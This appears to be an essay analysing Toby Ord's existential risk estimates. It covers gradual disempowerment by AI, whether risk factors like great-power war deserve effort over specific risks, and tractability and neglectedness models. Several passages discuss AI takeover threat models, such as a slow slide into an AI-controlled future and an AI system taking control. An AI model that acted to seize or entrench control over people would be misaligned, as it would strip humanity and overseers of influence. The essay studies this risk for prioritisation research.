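Jedlička objects that Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh both leave out resistance. In their accounts, feedback only makes things worse, whereas people who see their livelihoods disappearing tend to organise and fight back. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that competition would weaken it. But they do not show that it would, and this is probably the weakest step in their argument. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring either. The mere expectation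 of powerful AI could cause severe social conflict, so resistance might make gradual disempowerment less likely but war more likely.

### Does Ord's one in ten include these cases?

Kasirzadeh reads Ord as defending the view that existential catastrophes are sudden, based on his description of such a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But Ord also warned of "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over more and more power and inhuman values increasingly shape the world. The two passages are compatible, because a slow process can still have a decisive moment after which recovery is impossible, even if nobody notices it at the time.

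Whether Ord's one in ten estimate for unaligned AI includes the slow slide is harder to say. He mentioned it among "other threats", after a discussion of AI that seizes control. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird considered three possibilities:

- The estimate covers every kind of AI catastrophe.
- It covers only some kinds, and the others are negligible.
- It covers only some kinds, and the others are substantial risks for which Ord gave no number.

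Aird left the question open, but pointed out that Ord's table includes a risk of one in a billion. That makes it hard to believe that Ord omitted other AI risks because they were too small.

Ord's 10% estimate seems to include at least part of the slow slide. His breakdown of it for Wiblin and colleagues counts losing control of the future to something more intelligent than humanity, and doesn't require the loss to be quick. The estimate would not cover a slide caused by less capable AI, and it may not cover a dictator with obedient AI. Some of that risk may belong under "other risks of human origin", a category that includes dystopias and that Ord puts at 1 in 50.

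The most natural places for the different cases in Ord's table are therefore these:

| Case | Example | Probable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Social conditions make AI more dangerous | A company skips safety tests to beat a rival | Unaligned AI |
| AI makes another catastrophe more likely | AI that can find submarines prompts a nuclear first strike | Nuclear war |
| Structural change is the catastrophe | People permanently lose influence over states and economies | Unaligned AI, or other risks of human origin |

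AI's full effect on existential risk may therefore be larger than the entry for unaligned AI. But adding a separate entry for structural risk would count some catastrophes twice.

### Double catastrophes and likely stressors

It is easier to describe an indirect risk than to check whether the description is right, and climate change is a useful test case. Ord puts the direct existential risk from climate change at 0.1%, and guesses that it contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change matters much more than he estimates, largely because of its indirect effects.

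One common argument for a large indirect effect is that extreme warming might coincide with another disaster, such as a pandemic. But if two disasters are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Milder disasters are more likely, and two with a 1 in 10 chance each have a 1 in 100 chance of coinciding, but together they would have to be bad enough to destroy humanity's potential. The argument is stronger if one disaster makes the other much more likely, but Ord doubted that the link between climate change and pandemics is strong enough.

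Ordinary warming is a much more likely source of stress, because it uses up money, attention and goodwill between governments. If this raised the risk from AI from 10% to 11%, the added percentage point would be a hundred times the chance that the two 1 in 100 events coincide.

Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI already includes the effect of climate change, so removing that stress would lower the risk to about 9.1%, a fall of 0.9 percentage points. The same proportional effect on engineered pandemics would remove another 0.3 points. The total of 1.2 points is slightly above the top of Ord's range, though he offered the one-tenth increase only as a rough illustration.

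The same reasoning applies to Kasirzadeh's scenario. If it required five independent disasters with a 1 in 10 chance each, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. But the five problems are not independent, because the rapid spread of AI drives them all, and they don't have to be disasters. A moderate and quite likely loss of trust could add more to total risk than a blackout on three continents, if it made AI or engineered pandemics noticeably harder to control. Wiblin suggested that vivid details make stories about multiple disasters convincing, although each added detail makes a story less likely.

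### Hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures

Disaster researchers distinguish a hazard, such as a new pathogen, from a society's vulnerability to it, such as distrust of vaccines, and its exposure, such as the air routes that spread the infection. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) objected that research on existential risk concentrated too much on hazards, especially sudden ones that could kill everyone. They wanted researchers to consider all three together. Their paper came out two years before Ord's *The Precipice*, but the objection also applies to a table organised mainly by hazard.

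Ord could reply that the concept of risk factors already addresses this objection, because his measure applies equally well to distrust of vaccines and to a pathogen, and it doesn't require a sudden event.

This reply works for measuring a danger that someone has already thought of, but it is less helpful for finding new ones. In gradual disempowerment, society's dependence on AI is the vulnerability, and the same dependence becomes the catastrophe if it grows far enough. A researcher who lists hazards and then asks what would make each one worse could easily miss this, because there is no separate hazard to list.

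## Should effort go to risk factors or to specific risks?

All natural risks together, including asteroids, add about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, to total existential risk. Ord estimates that great-power war adds 1.7 points. On these figures, removing 1% of war's contribution would reduce existential risk more than ending every natural risk. Work on relations between the United States and China may therefore matter much more than work on asteroids.

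However, Ord warned Wiblin and colleagues that this is "a dangerous observation", because almost anything people already value can pass for a security factor. Better education probably lowers existential risk a little, for example, so a teacher could claim to be protecting humanity's future. Ord worried that people who care about existential risk would drift into generic work on popular causes and neglect the few problems where they could make an unusual difference. Even a very large factor can be a poor choice if almost everything in society affects it, because one person's share of the effect is then tiny. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, pointed out that the idea also makes it easy for people to justify whatever they already wanted to do.

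### What one more person can add

Ord and 80,000 Hours both compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. As *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) explains, the three multiply together:

**risk removed by one more person = importance × tractability × neglectedness**

Importance is how much total existential risk would fall if people solved the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person would increase effort, which is larger in a small field.

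Many people already work on great-power war. 80,000 Hours estimates the number at about 13,000, assuming that 5% of some 250,000 American officials in related jobs and 5% of 10,000 researchers work on it. Counting other countries could double or triple the total. The same page gives an older estimate of 400 people working on existential risk from AI. If the figures are 13,000 and 400, one more person increases the effort on war by less than 0.01% and the effort on AI by 0.25%, which is about 32 times as much. The AI field has surely grown since that estimate. If it now had 4,000 people, the increase would be about three times as large for AI as for war.

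Tractability is much harder to estimate, and Ord mostly avoids doing so. His principle of proportionality is that when problems are equally tractable, or nobody has any idea which is more tractable, the world should divide its effort among risks in proportion to how much each contributes to total risk. An individual should then help move the world towards that division, usually by joining whichever field has too few people.

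A model by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt shows the reasoning behind the principle. Suppose a problem is solved once enough people work on it, and we know so little about how many are needed that the number seems as likely to be between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000. Each doubling of the number of workers then adds the same chance of success, so if *z* people already work on the problem, one more adds a chance proportional to 1/*z*. If solving the problem would remove *R* percentage points of risk, the value of the extra person's work is proportional to *R*/*z*. The best division of effort makes *R*/*z* equal for every problem, since otherwise someone could do more good by switching. The number of people on each problem should therefore be proportional to *R*.

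On Ord's figures, six people should work on AI and two on engineered pandemics for every one who works on great-power war. But the estimates from 80,000 Hours imply that about 32 people work on war for every one who works on AI. Even if 4,000 people worked on AI, there would be three working on war for each of them. So a principle can give risk factors a share of the world's effort and still imply that the next person should work on a specific risk.

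The model doesn't apply when people know roughly how large a task is. A reader of the 2022 post gave the example of a Covid-19 vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because delivering a vaccine to billions of people costs far more. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

### Five risks at once, but ten times harder

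The 80,000 Hours profile of great-power conflict covers five risks, from conventional war to AI, and easing tension would reduce them all. But 80,000 Hours' best guess is that cutting the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than cutting a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe, by the same amount. With five times the benefit but ten times the difficulty, working on conflict would be about half as effective as working on the specific risk. Someone who would be two or three times more effective working on war should still choose war. 80,000 Hours calls this a very rough calculation that could easily be wrong.

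The calculation treats the five risks as equally large and equally affected by conflict. On Ord's figures, however, a 1% proportional cut in great-power war's contribution removes 0.017 percentage points of total risk, while a 1% cut in the risk from engineered pandemics removes 0.033. Pandemic work is therefore about twice as valuable even if the two cuts are equally hard to make. If the cut in war's contribution is ten times harder, pandemic work is about twenty times as valuable, and few people are so much better suited to diplomacy than to biosecurity that their fit would make up the difference.

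Ord's figure for war may be too low, especially if rivalry is responsible for much of the risk from AI. Suppose that 0.7 of his 1.7 points come through routes other than AI. The remaining point is then a tenth of his 10% estimate for AI. The table shows how many times more risk pandemic work removes than work on rivalry, for different values of that share and of the difficulty:

| Share of AI risk due to rivalry | Equally hard | Rivalry 3 times harder | Rivalry 10 times harder |
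|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 5.9 | 20 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

If rivalry is ten times harder to reduce, pandemic work is the better choice in every row, even the one where all AI risk comes from rivalry. The share of AI risk that comes from rivalry affects the result only if the difficulty ratio is about three or less. The result therefore depends mainly on the difficulty ratio, which is a guess and has the least evidence behind it of any number in the comparison.

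The tenfold guess is about how hard progress would be for the people who might attempt it, so it covers both tractability and neglectedness. Crowding alone could account for much of the difference. The 2022 post argues that most problems worth considering differ in tractability by less than a factor of 100. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if effort doubles. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the effort for a 10% chance, and few solvable problems are that hard. This range is consistent with either a tenfold difference in tractability or none.

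A crowded field can also contain neglected work. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reported that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out. Experts had to leave for other careers just as the last major nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia was approaching its end. Replacing one of those experts might do far more than adding another official to the 13,000.

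### What the critics of Ord's chapter got right

In a 2022 "red team" exercise, four critics spent seven weeks looking for flaws in the chapter of *The Precipice* that compares risks. Their main complaint was that Ord calls tractability essential but hardly tries to estimate it. They thought pandemics might be more tractable than AI, because scientists understand pathogens fairly well and the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering and policy problems. The complaint is valid, because Ord's table of risks is not enough to decide where effort should go if a tenfold difference in difficulty can outweigh most of the differences in size.

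They also objected that Ord does not justify the principle of proportionality, and that its apparent source does not either. In that source, Cotton-Barratt only conjectures that effort should be proportional to benefits when people know the benefits of solving each problem but not its difficulty. The principle does follow if every doubling of effort brings the same chance of success, so the missing justification is not a serious problem. More importantly, the principle no longer applies to anyone who accepts the tenfold guess, because they then have an opinion about tractability.

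The critics also complained that Ord offers several ways of judging a risk without saying how to combine them. One person might put AI first because it is the most probable catastrophe and may come without warning. Another might choose nuclear war because it could happen sooner and is also a risk factor. The critics saw no principled way to settle such a dispute. Ord's measure makes part of it easy to settle, since one can add nuclear war's indirect contribution to its direct risk of 0.1 points and compare the total with AI's 10. It remains unclear how much weight to give to a danger that could come sooner.

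The critics also distrusted Ord's reliance on expert judgement. They cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts often predict political and economic events less well than simple rules do. His finding is a good reason to ignore small differences between estimates. An error of a factor of two in either estimate can erase a twofold difference, but erasing a twentyfold difference takes a much larger error.

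Their alternative was to make humanity more resilient to any disaster, including ones nobody has thought of. They pointed to the banks that trusted their risk calculations before 2008 and then needed trillions of dollars in bailouts. Resilience would mean protecting supplies of food, water and medicine, and preserving the energy, materials and knowledge survivors would need to rebuild.

The case for resilience is strongest for the unforeseen risks that Ord puts at 1 in 30, since nobody can design a targeted defence against an unknown threat. But resilience still requires estimates, which critics hoped it would avoid, because the value of any security factor depends on how much total risk it would remove. Food stores could save many people after a nuclear war but would do little against a permanent tyranny or an AI system that had taken control. Since AI makes up more than half of Ord's total,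 resilience seems a useful addition to targeted work but a poor replacement for it.

### When nobody knows which way to push

Reducing international tension is difficult partly because a well-meant policy can increase it. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works and whether trade and cultural ties make states more peaceful. Some think that large nuclear arsenals have made great-power wars less likely but smaller wars more likely, because smaller wars seem safer to fight. Arsenals also make the worst possible war much worse. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if arsenals halved the chance of a great-power war and made each one three times as likely to end in an existential catastrophe, they would raise the risk from such wars by half.

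Unilateral restraint has a similar problem. A government that cares about the long-term future might cut its military budget to calm its rivals. This could slow the development of new weapons and make war less likely, but if war came anyway, a more ruthless state would be more likely to win. Before the Second World War, for example, more British and American military spending might have been good for the long-term future even if it made war more likely. In Clare's model, a victor is so unlikely to impose its values forever that restraint still looks better. Someone who thinks AI would make a permanent dictatorship much easier could reach the opposite conclusion.

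Doubt about whether a policy would lower or raise risk greatly reduces its expected benefit. If a policy has a 55% chance of lowering risk by some amount and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to lower risk. Doubt of this size would by itself make work on tension a tenth as productive.

Some ways of working on a specific risk are safer than others. Ord favours better air filtration, germicidal ultraviolet light and genetic sequencing that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, because these help defenders much more than attackers. They would also reduce ordinary colds and flu.

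But other targeted work can backfire too. Scientists have made pathogens more dangerous to learn which natural mutations to watch for, and these pathogens could escape from a laboratory. Japan started its biological weapons programme before the Second World War partly because of a treaty against such weapons, reasoning that anything Western powers wanted to ban must be effective. AI governance work may also backfire. According to a comment on the 2022 post, the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser found almost every AI governance intervention he examined as likely to do harm as good.

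Ord answers this kind of doubt by arguing that safety measures rarely backfire completely. Better shelters might make leaders slightly more willing to risk a nuclear war, for example, but that would usually cancel only part of the protection. He thinks people should ask whether a measure will probably help, since almost any measure has some argument against it. This approach is reasonable for shelters and air filters but less helpful for deterrence, where people disagree about which effect is larger.

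### Working on both at once

Some projects reduce both a risk factor and a specific risk. An agreement between rival states to slow their AI race could give companies more time for safety and make each government less afraid that the other was about to gain a decisive lead. 80,000 Hours sees opportunities for this kind of cooperation, but says too few people understand both international politics and AI risk.

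On Ord's figures, most of the benefit of such an agreement would come from making AI safer, so a friendly agreement that did nothing for AI safety would miss most of it. Cutting the risk from AI by 1% removes 0.1 percentage points of total risk. If 0.7 points of war's contribution come through routes other than AI, also cutting that contribution by 1% would remove only another 0.007 points.

Tension also affects whether states can reach agreements. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in a dispute over Taiwan, and after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's delegation reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. When Ord's book came out, that convention had a staff of four and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. More staff would help, but they could not make hostile governments agree to inspections. Where hostility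 is the main obstacle, easing it may be the most practical way to reduce a specific risk.

Some agreements need very little trust. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev found it so hard to communicate that they later set up the "red telephone" to write to each other directly. The two countries remained enemies, but neither wanted the other to start a war by mistake. A similar channel for AI could let one government tell another that a dangerous system had malfunctioned, before the other mistook the malfunction for an attack.
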